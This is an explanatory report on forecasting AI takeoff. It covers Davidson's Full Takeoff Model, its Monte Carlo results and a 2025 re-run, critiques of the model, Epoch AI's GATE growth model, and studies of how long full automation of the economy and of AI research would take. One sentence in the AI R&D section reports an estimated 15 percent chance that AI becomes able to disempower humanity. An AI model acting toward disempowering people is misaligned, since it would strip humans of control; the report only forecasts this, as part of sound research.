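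A smaller gap would shorten takeoff more than proportionally. Davidson expects developers to gain about one order of magnitude just by using a larger share of existing chips in one training run, which they can do quickly. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, that covers half of it, and closing the whole gap takes two or three years. In an extreme case, one company might buy most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and make its largest training run a hundred times larger.

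The eight-year figure leaves out any help from AI. Davidson describes it as the time takeoff would take if developers used their systems only for demonstrations.

### One step of the simulation

The Full Takeoff Model accounts for AI's help by simulating short time steps. At each step, it calculates which tasks AI can perform from the largest training run so far. The model's code fills in the levels around Davidson's two assumptions as follows.

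| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective FLOP needed for training |
|---|---|
| First tasks | 1 × 10^30 |
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20% | 1 × 10^32 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 |
| 100% | 1 × 10^36 |

More than half of the distance between the milestones, measured in orders of magnitude, lies beyond the 50 percent level.

Suppose the largest training run has just reached 10^32 effective FLOP, so AI can perform 20 percent of tasks. If there are enough chips, AI takes over those tasks, and the formulas in the previous section imply that the output of goods and services rises to between 1.25 and about 2 times its earlier level. The same formulas apply to research on chips and algorithms. The effects of automation and investment multiply, so if companies double the input of people and equipment to hardware research, and AI doubles the effective input again, the total is four times as large.

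The extra research improves chips and algorithms, and the extra output provides more money for training. If yearly GDP growth rises from 3 to 7 percent, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster.

Suppose that over the following year the quality of algorithms rises 1.5-fold, FLOP per dollar rises 1.4-fold and spending on the largest run doubles. Effective compute then rises 4.2-fold, to 4.2 × 10^32. Interpolation between the levels in the table implies that AI can now perform about 31 percent of tasks. The next step begins with more automation, so research speeds up again.

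Physical limits slow this feedback. Davidson assumes that hardware research, like the rest of the economy, depends partly on equipment that AI can't replace. He guesses that unlimited AI without extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the computing power needed for experiments plays the same role as equipment.

### The investment trigger at 6 percent

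In the simulation, "wake up" happens when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks by value. On Davidson's figures, this would be worth roughly $3 trillion a year. When he wrote, companies were investing only tens of billions of dollars a year in AI hardware and software. He expected them to invest much more once they noticed this gap, perhaps after an impressive demonstration well before AI earned that much.

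At the trigger, inputs to hardware research start growing by about 17 percent a year instead of 4, and labor in software research by about 25 percent instead of 20. Developers also start to triple the share of the world's chips they use in the largest run. Since the trigger comes before the 20 percent milestone, all of takeoff happens at the faster growth rates.

Real investors are unlikely to change their behavior at a single threshold. Davidson doesn't model their incentives and calls his assumptions about investment "hacky." Companies have already committed large sums, but this doesn't show whether the trigger has been reached, because he had in mind trillions of dollars across all of AI production, including chip factories.

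### How eight years became three

The full simulation includes delays and complications that the simple division leaves out. Without automation, these lengthen takeoff from 8 years to about 12. Adding automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster, so it lasts about 5 years when every input is set to Davidson's best guess.

To find out how much Davidson's uncertainty matters, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. For most inputs, he had chosen a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. The simulation drew the effective compute needed for AGI from Cotra's distribution, shifted up by a factor of ten.

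The inputs were correlated. If spending grew quickly in one area of AI, it usually grew quickly in others too. Runs in which AGI was hard to train tended to have a wider gap. The program redrew the other inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research and development (R&D).

This last rule removed many runs with a wide gap, because a wide gap combined with easily trained AGI would mean AI was already doing a lot of work. The median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the median length of takeoff fell from 5 years to about 4. The median length then fell to about 3 years because in many runs AI research was easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up its own development when takeoff began.

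| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% | Year of the 100 percent milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 2025 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 2029 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2032 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 2043 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 2070 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 2100 or later |
| 99th | 28 | 2100 or later |

The two columns rank the runs separately, so the run with the median takeoff is not necessarily one that reaches full automation in 2043. The takeoff lengths include only runs that reach full automation before 2100, and more than a tenth of runs don't. Cotra's method gave a median date of 2053 with the same distribution of training requirements. Davidson's date is earlier mainly because he includes AI's contribution to its own progress and expects more spending on training.

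Davidson ranks the amount of effective compute AGI needs as the most important input for the length of takeoff, followed by the effective FLOP gap. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved to 2033.

Five years before the 100 percent milestone, world output in the simulations is doubling every 8.4 years in the median case. Two years before it, the doubling time is 2.4 years, and one year before it, 0.7 years. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model includes no delay between developing AI and deploying it.

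### Why the published dates differ

Published descriptions of the model give several dates for full automation. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the interactive website reports a median of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, compared with 2043 and 2.9 years in Davidson's summary. Epoch AI was still developing the model when it launched the site. The site also measures effective compute against the algorithms of 2022, while Davidson's summary uses those of 2020. This may account for part of the difference, because a requirement of 10^36 FLOP is slightly harder to meet when it assumes better algorithms.

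The site's preset scenario reaches full automation in about 2040. It is a single run with every input at its best guess, so its date need not match the middle date from 10,000 runs with varying inputs. But Davidson's summary also gives 2044 for a best-guess run, which suggests that the site and the summary use different settings too.

Much of this could come from the model's setting for whether AI can make up for less training by thinking longer. OpenAI found that having a model generate 100 solutions to a math problem and choose the best improved its performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson expects that by the time developers could train AGI, there will be enough hardware to run about 10 trillion copies, far more than they would need. They could instead train a weaker system earlier and give each copy more time to think. Including this option makes his best-guess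 date about five years earlier.

### The 2025 re-run

In 2025 a forecaster who had discussed the model with Davidson re-ran it with two changes. The first was to the growth rate of effective compute, which was about 2.5-fold a year in the original preset. Newer estimates from Epoch AI had developers using four to five times as much physical computation each year as the year before, and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient, for a combined growth of roughly 12-fold a year. The faster rate shortens the time needed to cross four orders of magnitude from ten years to less than four.

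The forecaster's second change was to lower the starting point. The forecaster estimated that AI systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5 percent of AI R&D tasks, and that developers had trained them with about 10^27 effective FLOP. In the original model, the first tasks became automatable at 10^30. Shifting the whole scale down to fit the new estimate reduced the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32.

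Faster growth alone moved the preset's date from 2040 to late 2034, and the new starting point alone moved it to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028. The forecaster then built three scenarios, whose average date for full automation was about 2030.

| Scenario | AI R&D share in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100%, in orders of magnitude | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | 2026 |
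| Central | 2.5% | 6 | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | 2035 |

In the central scenario, the forecaster slowed the growth of both computation and algorithms from 2025 onward, because continued 12-fold growth would require leading companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars each on data centers by about 2030. In the conservative scenario, growth slows much more, as it might if investors lost interest.

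The central scenario came with predictions for the end of each year.

| End of year | Share of AI R&D tasks that AI can automate | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At least 10% | AI companies' revenue rises 3- to 10-fold, and early agents begin to work |
| 2026 | At least 20% | Most of society wakes up to AGI, investment surges, and some industries see mass layoffs |
| 2027 | 50% | AI outperforms people at nearly every mental task that takes less than a week |
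| 2028 | 100%, along with the rest of the economy's tasks | Takeoff is probably complete |

The forecaster thought the 10 percent figure for 2025 was probably somewhat too high, and the figures for 2027 and 2028 somewhat too low, because of the shape of the curve the model uses to convert effective compute into a share of tasks. The figures are predictions about capability, so records of actual use can't test them directly.

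The growth rates are better supported than the 2.5 percent. Epoch AI estimated the growth rates from records of real training runs. The 2.5 percent is the forecaster's judgment, based on tests of AI on research engineering and interviews with researchers, and the forecaster concedes that it is hard to ground in data. The forecaster also used a share of AI R&D to estimate the requirement for automating the entire economy. In the original model, AI research is easier to automate than other work, so this step probably makes full economic automation look easier than it is. The forecaster responds that fully automated research would improve AI so fast that the rest of the economy's tasks would be automated within about a year.

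The re-run moved the start of takeoff from 2036 to 2026 but shortened the interval from 20 to 100 percent automation only from about four years to two or three. Faster growth and a lower requirement bring both milestones forward, so a forecast of the years between them can be accurate even if the forecast dates are wrong.

### How far to trust the inputs

The re-run also exposed the original forecast's reliance on investment figures that Davidson describes in the *Takeoff speeds report* as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data." Varying the inputs 10,000 times shows what his guesses imply, but it can't correct them if the ranges are wrong. His assumption about algorithms was deliberately cautious. Most measurements showed their quality doubling every one to two years, but he assumed 2.5 years for progress toward AGI and noted that a more aggressive figure would bring AGI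 forward by two to five years.

The reviewer compared the project to trying to forecast the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but also called the model close to the best that this kind of analysis can do. The reviewer recommended testing the model by starting it in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the next ten years. This would be a weak test, because Davidson had chosen some of the inputs to fit those years.

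Critics disagree about whether the model's dates are too early or too late. Kannegieter, who presented a review of the model to Davidson, gave five arguments for later median dates. The invited reviewer thought that takeoff could well come sooner and go faster than the model predicts, because a new technique might suddenly make AI much more capable. One example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The reviewer thought this looked like a new kind of ability, which a measure of algorithmic efficiency would miss. Davidson gives about a 6 percent chance that AI will make a jump around the human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

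The reviewer also questioned whether gains from hardware and algorithms simply multiply. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, grew with the size of the training run. The reviewer calculated that this advantage would be about 150 times larger than the model assumes by the time training runs grew from their 2022 size to 10^36 FLOP. Three such advances would make the error a factor of several million. If the advantages of future algorithms also grow with scale, full automation will come earlier than Davidson forecasts.

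### Research in parallel

Davidson ranks the penalty for running research in parallel as the third most important input for the length of takeoff. Ten researchers usually make less than ten times as much progress as one, because they duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. The penalty matters for automation because AI would add a huge number of researchers at once. Without it, the model would count a million AI researchers as a million times as useful as one, and greatly overestimate how fast algorithms and chips could improve.

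The model therefore includes a penalty, but its size is uncertain. Davidson also estimates how quickly the returns to research fall as the easier discoveries run out. Both estimates are based on data about human researchers. AI copies might coordinate better than people, or they might duplicate each other's work even more because they share the same training.

### The shape of the automation curve

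One critic who examined the model's code found a problem with how it sets the levels below 20 percent. The code spaces them according to the gap between the 20 and 100 percent levels, so raising the requirement for full automation lowers the requirements for the earliest stages. For example, if the 20 percent level stays at 10^32 effective FLOP but the 100 percent level rises from 10^36 to 10^39, the 5 percent level falls from about 4 × 10^30 to about 3 × 10^29. AI then reaches the 6 percent trigger about two and a half years earlier, and investment jumps sooner.

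Real tasks don't require this. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the lower levels fixed, the early milestones did not move.

The same critic questioned one of Davidson's main conclusions, that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI if AGI itself is equally hard to develop. In the model, a wider gap puts the 20 percent level within reach sooner, which gives AI more time to speed up research. The conclusion follows when only the gap changes, but the real causes of a slow takeoff might also change other inputs and delay AGI. For example, if companies find AI difficult to fit into their work, takeoff will be slower and AI will also contribute less to research.

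### Data and deployment delays

The model does not separately account for training data or the simulated environments in which AI practices tasks. Davidson acknowledges that this could make the forecast takeoff too fast or too slow, depending on how quickly developers can get more of both. Computing power was doubling every one to three years, but high-quality data was not. A shortage could lead to a scenario the model can't represent, in which AI automates the easy tasks but lacks the data for the rest, and investors pull out before full automation. Takeoff would then be long even if AGI required little computation.

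Deployment is also instantaneous in the model. As soon as AI can profitably do a task, it does that task everywhere, and the people who did it before switch to other tasks. Delays would weaken the feedback from automation to research and so lengthen takeoff. Davidson expects delays to be short where they matter most, in AI research and chip production, because these fields face fewer regulations and don't depend on customers' trust in AI.

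The one-year limit in his definition of "readily" partly allows for delays and leads him to assume a narrower gap. The reviewer doubted that a narrower gap is a good substitute for the delays themselves. Some of the model's runs end in explosive growth, with each improvement in AI producing the next one faster. This acceleration can continue only if the time between inventing a technique and using it shrinks toward zero. A fixed delay of a few months would eventually limit the speed, however narrow the gap.

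Davidson used his judgment to adjust for these problems. He lengthened his estimate of takeoff by about 30 percent to account for delays and for work the model leaves out, such as gathering data. He also raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about 10 percentage points, mostly to allow for sudden jumps. His final median was still 3 years, but his 10th to 90th percentile range widened to between 0.3 and 20 years.

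## Growth models with chosen investment and persistent bottlenecks

Davidson's simulation includes a rule that investment jumps when AI can do 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents a later model, Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, which instead calculates investment from the value of the automation it would produce. Other economists have modeled how the tasks left to people hold back growth, and some of their results imply that the last tasks will take far longer to automate than Davidson expects.

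### From investment to effective compute

In GATE, an imaginary planner continually divides the economy's output between household consumption and investment in AI chips, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner aims to maximize the value of consumption over all future years, with later consumption counting for less. It therefore buys chips only if the automation they allow will eventually be worth more than the consumption given up.

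The *GATE* paper starts from the price of Nvidia's H100, a chip that cost about $30,000 and could perform about 10^15 FLOP a second. One dollar therefore bought enough hardware to perform about 10^18 FLOP a year. This price holds only for small orders. If the whole world expands its computing power at once, chip factories become a bottleneck, because a new one takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to start producing. In GATE, each additional chip costs more the faster the planner expands. About 30 percent of the chips also fail or become obsolete every year. Better chip designs help only new purchases, while better algorithms also increase the effective compute of every installed chip.

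The planner then divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Using more compute to run a system can make up for some missing training, as in Davidson's model. In the paper's example, a system trained with 10^30 effective FLOP can do tasks that would normally require 10^31 FLOP of training, if it uses 100 times as much compute on each task. This substitution is limited, so harder tasks still require a larger training run.

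### The automation function

GATE converts effective compute into a share of tasks with a formula that has two main parameters. One is T, the effective compute needed to automate all tasks. The other is G, the effective FLOP gap, here measured from T down to the point where automation starts to rise. If s is the share of tasks AI could already do at the start and C is the effective compute of the largest training run, including any boost from extra running time, then:

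task share = s + (1 − s) × (G − log₁₀(T ÷ C)) ÷ G

The formula applies within the gap. Below the gap the share stays at s, and above T it is 100 percent.

Suppose, using Davidson's figures, that T is 10^36, G is 4 and s is close to zero. Automation begins at 10^32 effective FLOP, and every tenfold increase then adds 25 percentage points. AI can do 20 percent of tasks at about 6 × 10^32 and all of them at 10^36, so going from 20 to 100 percent takes 3.2 orders of magnitude, or four-fifths of the gap. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, which is Davidson's estimate for growth without help from AI, that takes 6.4 years. At the 12-fold yearly growth used in the 2025 re-run of his model, it takes 3 years.

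*GATE* suggests in a footnote that readers could treat the lower end of the gap as the point where AI automates 10 or 20 percent of tasks. This would make the gap match Davidson's, but it fits the formula only if s is also 10 or 20 percent. Otherwise the formula puts the 20 percent milestone partway through the gap. Two people who assume a gap of four orders of magnitude may therefore mean different things.

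Epoch AI sets the share s so that spending on computing in the model matches actual spending as a percentage of world output. This method mixes adoption with capability, as Davidson's estimate from the size of the AI market does. GATE also includes all labor tasks, without separating mental from manual work, so its 100 percent point is harder to reach than Davidson's.

Epoch AI chose a straight line on a logarithmic scale for simplicity, but the software could use any other curve. The choice matters most for the last tasks to be automated, because a straight line means that going from 90 to 100 percent takes as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as going from 20 to 30 percent. If effective compute is growing faster by then, the last tenth of tasks takes less time than any earlier tenth.

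### How automation raises output in GATE

Once AI can do a task, the planner can assign "digital workers" to it. The number of digital workers equals the computing power set aside for the task divided by the amount needed to match one person. Harder tasks need more computing power per digital worker. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that AI can't do still limit the combined total across all tasks.

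GATE then combines this total with capital and with a fixed resource such as land:

output = A × (combined labor tasks)^(1 − α − μ) × capital^α × land^μ

A is a constant, and α and μ set the importance of capital and land. Unlike Davidson's model, this formula puts no ceiling on output when capital is fixed. For example, if the exponent on labor tasks were 0.6, a hundredfold increase in them would raise output about 16-fold with no new capital, and another hundredfold increase would raise it about 16-fold again. GATE therefore allows faster growth after full automation than Davidson's assumptions would with the same capital.

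The two models also differ in how AI affects research. In Davidson's model, AI takes over research tasks directly. In GATE, progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much money the planner spends on research, regardless of whether people or AI do the work, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer.

By default, workers who lose a task to AI move immediately to the tasks that remain. Users can instead assume that displaced workers never work again. With unlimited AI and Davidson's exponent, automating half of all tasks multiplies the combined output of labor tasks by at most 8 if workers move and 4 if they don't. At 90 percent automation, the limits are 1,000 and 100. Even so, the *GATE* paper reports that the choice between the two assumptions typically has only a modest effect on the path of growth. That is plausible if digital workers soon outnumber people by so much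 that extra human labor matters little, or if AI reaches the remaining tasks quickly.

### What a planner can't show about investors

The planner in GATE has much better information than any investor. In the basic version, it knows exactly how much effective compute each task requires. It also counts every benefit of research, including those that go to competitors of the company that paid for it. A real company would invest less if it expected to capture only part of the gain, and the *GATE* paper warns that ignoring this could substantially bias the model toward fast progress.

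Epoch AI offers two optional corrections. The first makes the planner underestimate how productive research is. The second makes the planner unsure whether AI will get permanently stuck at some level, such as 40 percent of tasks. Once larger training runs take AI past that level, the planner rules out that possibility and invests more. But AI always reaches 100 percent eventually, so a permanent plateau never actually occurs in the model.

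Even with these corrections, a planner does not face the pressures on companies to borrow money, satisfy shareholders or keep up with a rival, which could push actual investment above or below the planner's choice. GATE can estimate how much investment would be worthwhile if its assumptions are true, which helps judge whether current spending is too low or too high, but it can't predict what companies will spend. Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the results are not its forecasts, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns.

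### Measuring seventy years of automation

GATE takes the requirements for automation as inputs, while Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how automation has proceeded so far. They study US private business since 1950 and five individual sectors, including agriculture and computers. The March 2026 version is preliminary, so its numbers may change.

No official statistics record what share of tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 tasks that each sector has needed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. They then asked it to judge how far machines had automated each task in each decade. They averaged these ratings, weighting all tasks equally, and found the following for private business.

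| Year | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% |
| 1975 | 55% |
| 2000 | 72% |
| 2023 | 81% |

These figures cover every kind of machine, from tractors to software. Davidson's scale uses 2020 weights, which give almost no weight to tasks that machines had already taken over, so it measures automation of roughly the fifth of tasks that people still do. The figures therefore don't mean that the economy is four-fifths of the way to his 100 percent milestone.

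Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti combine this rate with official productivity data to work out whether machines or people have improved faster. They calculate that labor-augmenting productivity, roughly how much each worker contributes, grew 2.3 percent a year. Part of that growth came from automation itself, because workers who concentrate on fewer tasks can do more of each. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, this effect accounts for at least 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points, which leaves almost nothing for people getting better at their tasks or for any other source of growth.

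Machines must therefore account for most of the gains. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machine productivity on automated tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity on the rest. The difference was at least 9.5 points in the computer sector and more than 3 points in every sector. These minimums depend on the assumption that newly automated tasks used at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines. Employers would then tend to automate the tasks on which human labor is most expensive.

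In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task doesn't raise productivity immediately, because a firm switches when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker. Productivity rises afterward because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. They calculated that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain) would have disappeared.

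The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's ratings. If the true rate of automation was half what the ratings imply, the minimum advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the ratings many times to estimate the error in them. Repetition will show whether ChatGPT is consistent, but ChatGPT could be consistently wrong, so checking a sample of tasks against historical records would be a better test.

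### How slowly growth accelerates

Jones and Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links," and their elasticity of 0.3 makes them very restrictive. As evidence that the elasticity is below 1, they note that the share of US business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. The share fell because computing became so abundant that extra computing was worth little.

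The elasticity has a large effect on what Davidson's 100 percent milestone would be worth. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labor accounts for a third of GDP and ask what would happen if machines did all of it with unlimited productivity:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − share automated))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With an elasticity σ of 0.3, GDP rises by 18 percent. The same formula gives Davidson's fourfold increase if the share is half and the elasticity is two-thirds. Most of the disagreement comes from the elasticity, since keeping Davidson's share but using 0.3 would reduce his result to a gain of about 35 percent. The calculation leaves out new capital and workers moving to other tasks, both of which would raise the gain.

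Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output again. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. One continues the historical pattern of private business, and the other makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer sector has.

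If the historical pattern continues, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without any acceleration. If every sector improves like computers, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, meaning in practice that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. Income stays finite if some essential tasks always require people.

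Most of the difference comes from a single number, Φ. It is the percentage by which output per person rises in the long run for each 1 percent increase in total output, through new ideas and the automation they allow. This assumes that the last tasks are automated ever more slowly but that no task is permanently out of reach. Under the computer pattern, Φ is 2.06, and because this is above 1, each round of growth produces a larger one. Under the historical pattern, Φ is 0.95, just below 1, so growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year but takes a very long time to get there.

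The simulations also vary whether machines can eventually do the last 3 percent of tasks. Under the historical pattern, this makes almost no difference to growth for 75 years. Growth over the next few decades would therefore provide little evidence about whether full automation is possible.

Jones and Tonetti regard their two patterns as extremes, but the faster one is not clearly an upper limit. In the past, engineers mostly had to develop a new machine for each task. An AI system that could learn most mental work might take over many of the remaining tasks at once, even if no earlier machine had improved faster than computers did. Some of Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work, such as rewiring a renovated building, also include physical labor that Davidson's milestone does not require AI to do.

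### Automation that depends on data

Lack of data could also slow the last tasks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which doing a task produces the data that AI needs to learn it. A law firm's case files, for example, record how lawyers work, and can later help train a system to replace them. Each task's data grows by the amount of the task that people or machines perform. AI's productivity at the task rises with data, but with diminishing returns:

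AI productivity = constant × data^η, with η between 0 and 1

If η is 0.2, the value used in the paper's illustrations, doubling the data raises productivity by about 15 percent. Firms switch to AI when it becomes cheaper than labor.

When tasks are complements, bottlenecks help to bring about their own automation. The economy needs the scarce tasks, so it keeps performing them, and this generates the data to automate them. Farboodi and colleagues prove that the automated share then approaches 100 percent. But if the stock of capital, including computing hardware, is fixed, it never quite arrives. After enough time has passed, the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to:

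time^(−η ÷ (1 − η))

With η at 0.2, the exponent is −0.25. The elapsed time must then grow 16-fold for the human share to halve, so if one halving ended in year 10, the next would end in year 160. With η at 0.5, the elapsed time only has to double. In one illustration, automation rises quickly to about 95 percent of tasks and then slows sharply. The model wasn't fitted to real data, so neither the 95 percent nor the speed of the early rise is a forecast.

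Data from one task can also help AI learn another. In simulations, this raises the automated share but does not change how slowly it approaches 100 percent in the long run. It can even delay automation in the rest of the economy if data from software work mainly improves AI at other software work, because AI then becomes so productive at software that the available hardware goes there.

The result changes when the economy can invest in more capital. AI then increases output, which pays for more hardware and generates more data, and the economy reaches full automation in finite time. However, the proof assumes that all tasks are equally easy to automate, so it leaves out the differences that would make some tasks take longer to automate than others.

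### How long the stretch from 20 to 100 percent lasts

In the models of Jones and Tonetti and of Farboodi and colleagues, a task counts as automated when firms find machines cheaper, while the GATE formula describes what AI could do. To put Jones and Tonetti's results on a scale closer to Davidson's, one can count only the tasks that people still do now and treat them as equally valuable. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the historical rate, they would do 20 percent of today's human tasks in about 13 years and 90 percent in about 135, but would never reach 100 percent. The simulations end sooner because the rate increases.

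| Model | Time from 20% to 100% | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | About 3 to 6 years with a gap of four orders of magnitude and the growth rates above | Size of the gap, and how fast investment increases effective compute |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern | Roughly three decades, or never | Whether machines can do every task |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | More than 60 years, or never | Speed of machine improvement, and whether machines can do every task |
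| Farboodi and colleagues, fixed capital | Never complete | Diminishing returns to data |
| Farboodi and colleagues, growing capital | Finite, but with no date | Growth of capital and data together |

The largest disagreement is about how quickly the last tasks will be automated. GATE reaches 100 percent within a few years because its users specify an amount of compute that is enough to automate every task, and its straight line makes the final tasks no harder than the earlier ones. Jones and Tonetti's history doesn't support a quick finish, since the rate of automation in private business has slowed slightly since 2000. But that history is only weak evidence against a quick finish, because no machine in that period could learn most kinds of mental work.

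Partial automation could also last a long time even if AI reached a capability milestone early. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, people keep the last tasks because their labor is cheaper than the computing power needed to replace them, even when AI could do the work. Davidson's definition largely leaves out that cost, so AI could reach his 100 percent milestone while people were still doing many of those tasks, if the world had enough hardware to replace them.

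## Thresholds for automating AI research and how they are forecast

Forecasters also set milestones for one small part of the economy, the work of improving AI itself. Davidson uses the same percentages for this work as for cognitive work in general. AI reaches his 20 percent threshold for AI research and development (R&D) when it could readily automate 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in research on AI software and hardware. Many recent forecasts cover only AI R&D and are easy to mistake for forecasts about the whole economy.

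### A much smaller basket of work

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson put yearly spending at about $20 billion on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research. The world's workers earned about $50 trillion. Even if all the research money had gone to wages, this research would have made up about 0.24 percent of the economic basket. An AI that could do all of it and nothing else would barely change the share of the economy that AI could automate. In practice, the automatable shares of AI research and of the economy would rise together to some extent, because an AI that can write research code can also write code for a bank.

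The number of workers to replace differs just as much. Davidson counted tens of thousands of people working on software for the most advanced AI systems. Replacing them takes far fewer running copies of an AI than replacing everyone who does mental work, so a chip shortage is less likely to delay the R&D thresholds.

Automating AI research also speeds up AI progress directly. Davidson guessed that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI R&D would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 percent about 1.8 times as fast. These immediate gains shrink over time because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

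Davidson expects the use of AI in AI research to follow its capabilities closely, because regulators and customers cause few delays inside AI companies. A company might even keep its best system for its own research to help improve the next one. Partly for this reason, he estimated about a 15 percent chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

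### Whether research comes first

Davidson expects AI to reach each R&D threshold before the matching economic one. There is plenty of code to train on, and most AI research doesn't require handling physical objects. AI researchers also know their own work better than other people's jobs, and the value of AI research will rise as AGI gets closer. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* adds that AI companies hold private training data, such as the full history of their code, and can choose which work to automate first. The companies' forecasts that AI research will be automated first may therefore be self-fulfilling.

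Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the opposing case. It argues that most of a researcher's tasks require more than reasoning, such as acting independently, working with images and other media, and keeping track of a long project. By the time AI can do the entire job, it could also do most other jobs, which together are worth more than research. Companies also capture only part of the benefit of research, which gives them less reason to use AI for it.

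Epoch AI's argument is about replacing researchers completely, so it applies mostly to the 100 percent threshold. It gives little reason to doubt that AI will do the first 20 or 40 percent of research tasks early, since much of that work is programming. The Full Takeoff Model assumes that training requirements are only slightly lower for automating R&D than for automating the economy. Davidson ranks the size of this difference as the fifth most important input for the length of takeoff.

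### Why research takes longer to go from 20 to 100 percent

Although research reaches 20 percent earlier, the Full Takeoff Model gives it a longer interval from 20 to 100 percent.

| Percentile | Years for the economy | Years for AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |

After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson settled on medians of 3 and 5 years. If the training requirements for AGI are much lower, the model's medians fall to 1.7 and 3.7 years, making the R&D interval more than twice as long as the other.

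The interval from 20 to 100 percent automation can be longer for research than for the economy because it starts earlier, when AI is still giving research only a little help. Suppose AI can automate 20 percent of research tasks at the start of 2030 and 20 percent of economic tasks at the start of 2032. By 2032, AI may be doing 40 percent of research tasks or more, and progress is faster. If research reaches 100 percent in early 2034 and the economy does so at the end of that year, the research interval is a little over four years and the economic one just under three.

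A toy model in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy summary shows how strong this effect can be. Let x be the fraction of the effective FLOP gap that developers still have to cross. Without AI's help, they move at a constant speed and cross the last fraction f in f units of time. If AI's help makes their speed 1/x, they cross it in:

time = f² ÷ 2

Crossing the last 80 percent then takes 0.32 units of time instead of 0.8, the same 2.5-fold speedup as in Davidson's full simulation. In this toy model, developers spend 44 percent of the 0.32 units on the first quarter of the distance. A count that starts after that quarter is therefore much shorter, even if it ends somewhat later.

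### Computing power for experiments

AI could do all the thinking in research and still have to wait for test results, because researchers test new algorithms by training models, which requires chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its products.

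How much limited computing power slows automated research depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If the two are equally important and complement each other as strongly as tasks do in Davidson's model, no number of AI researchers could speed up software research more than fourfold without more chips. If they substitute for each other more easily, AI researchers could keep adding to progress by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Economists have tried to measure how easily they substitute from the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but the results are inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff and the same chips, or with the same staff and twice the chips.

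New algorithms may also need larger training runs to be of any use. One analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found algorithms improving about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. They illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

capability = training compute × (algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller)

With 100 units of compute, doubling efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs only because they expected to have them. If so, AI could look for other kinds of algorithms when chips are scarce.

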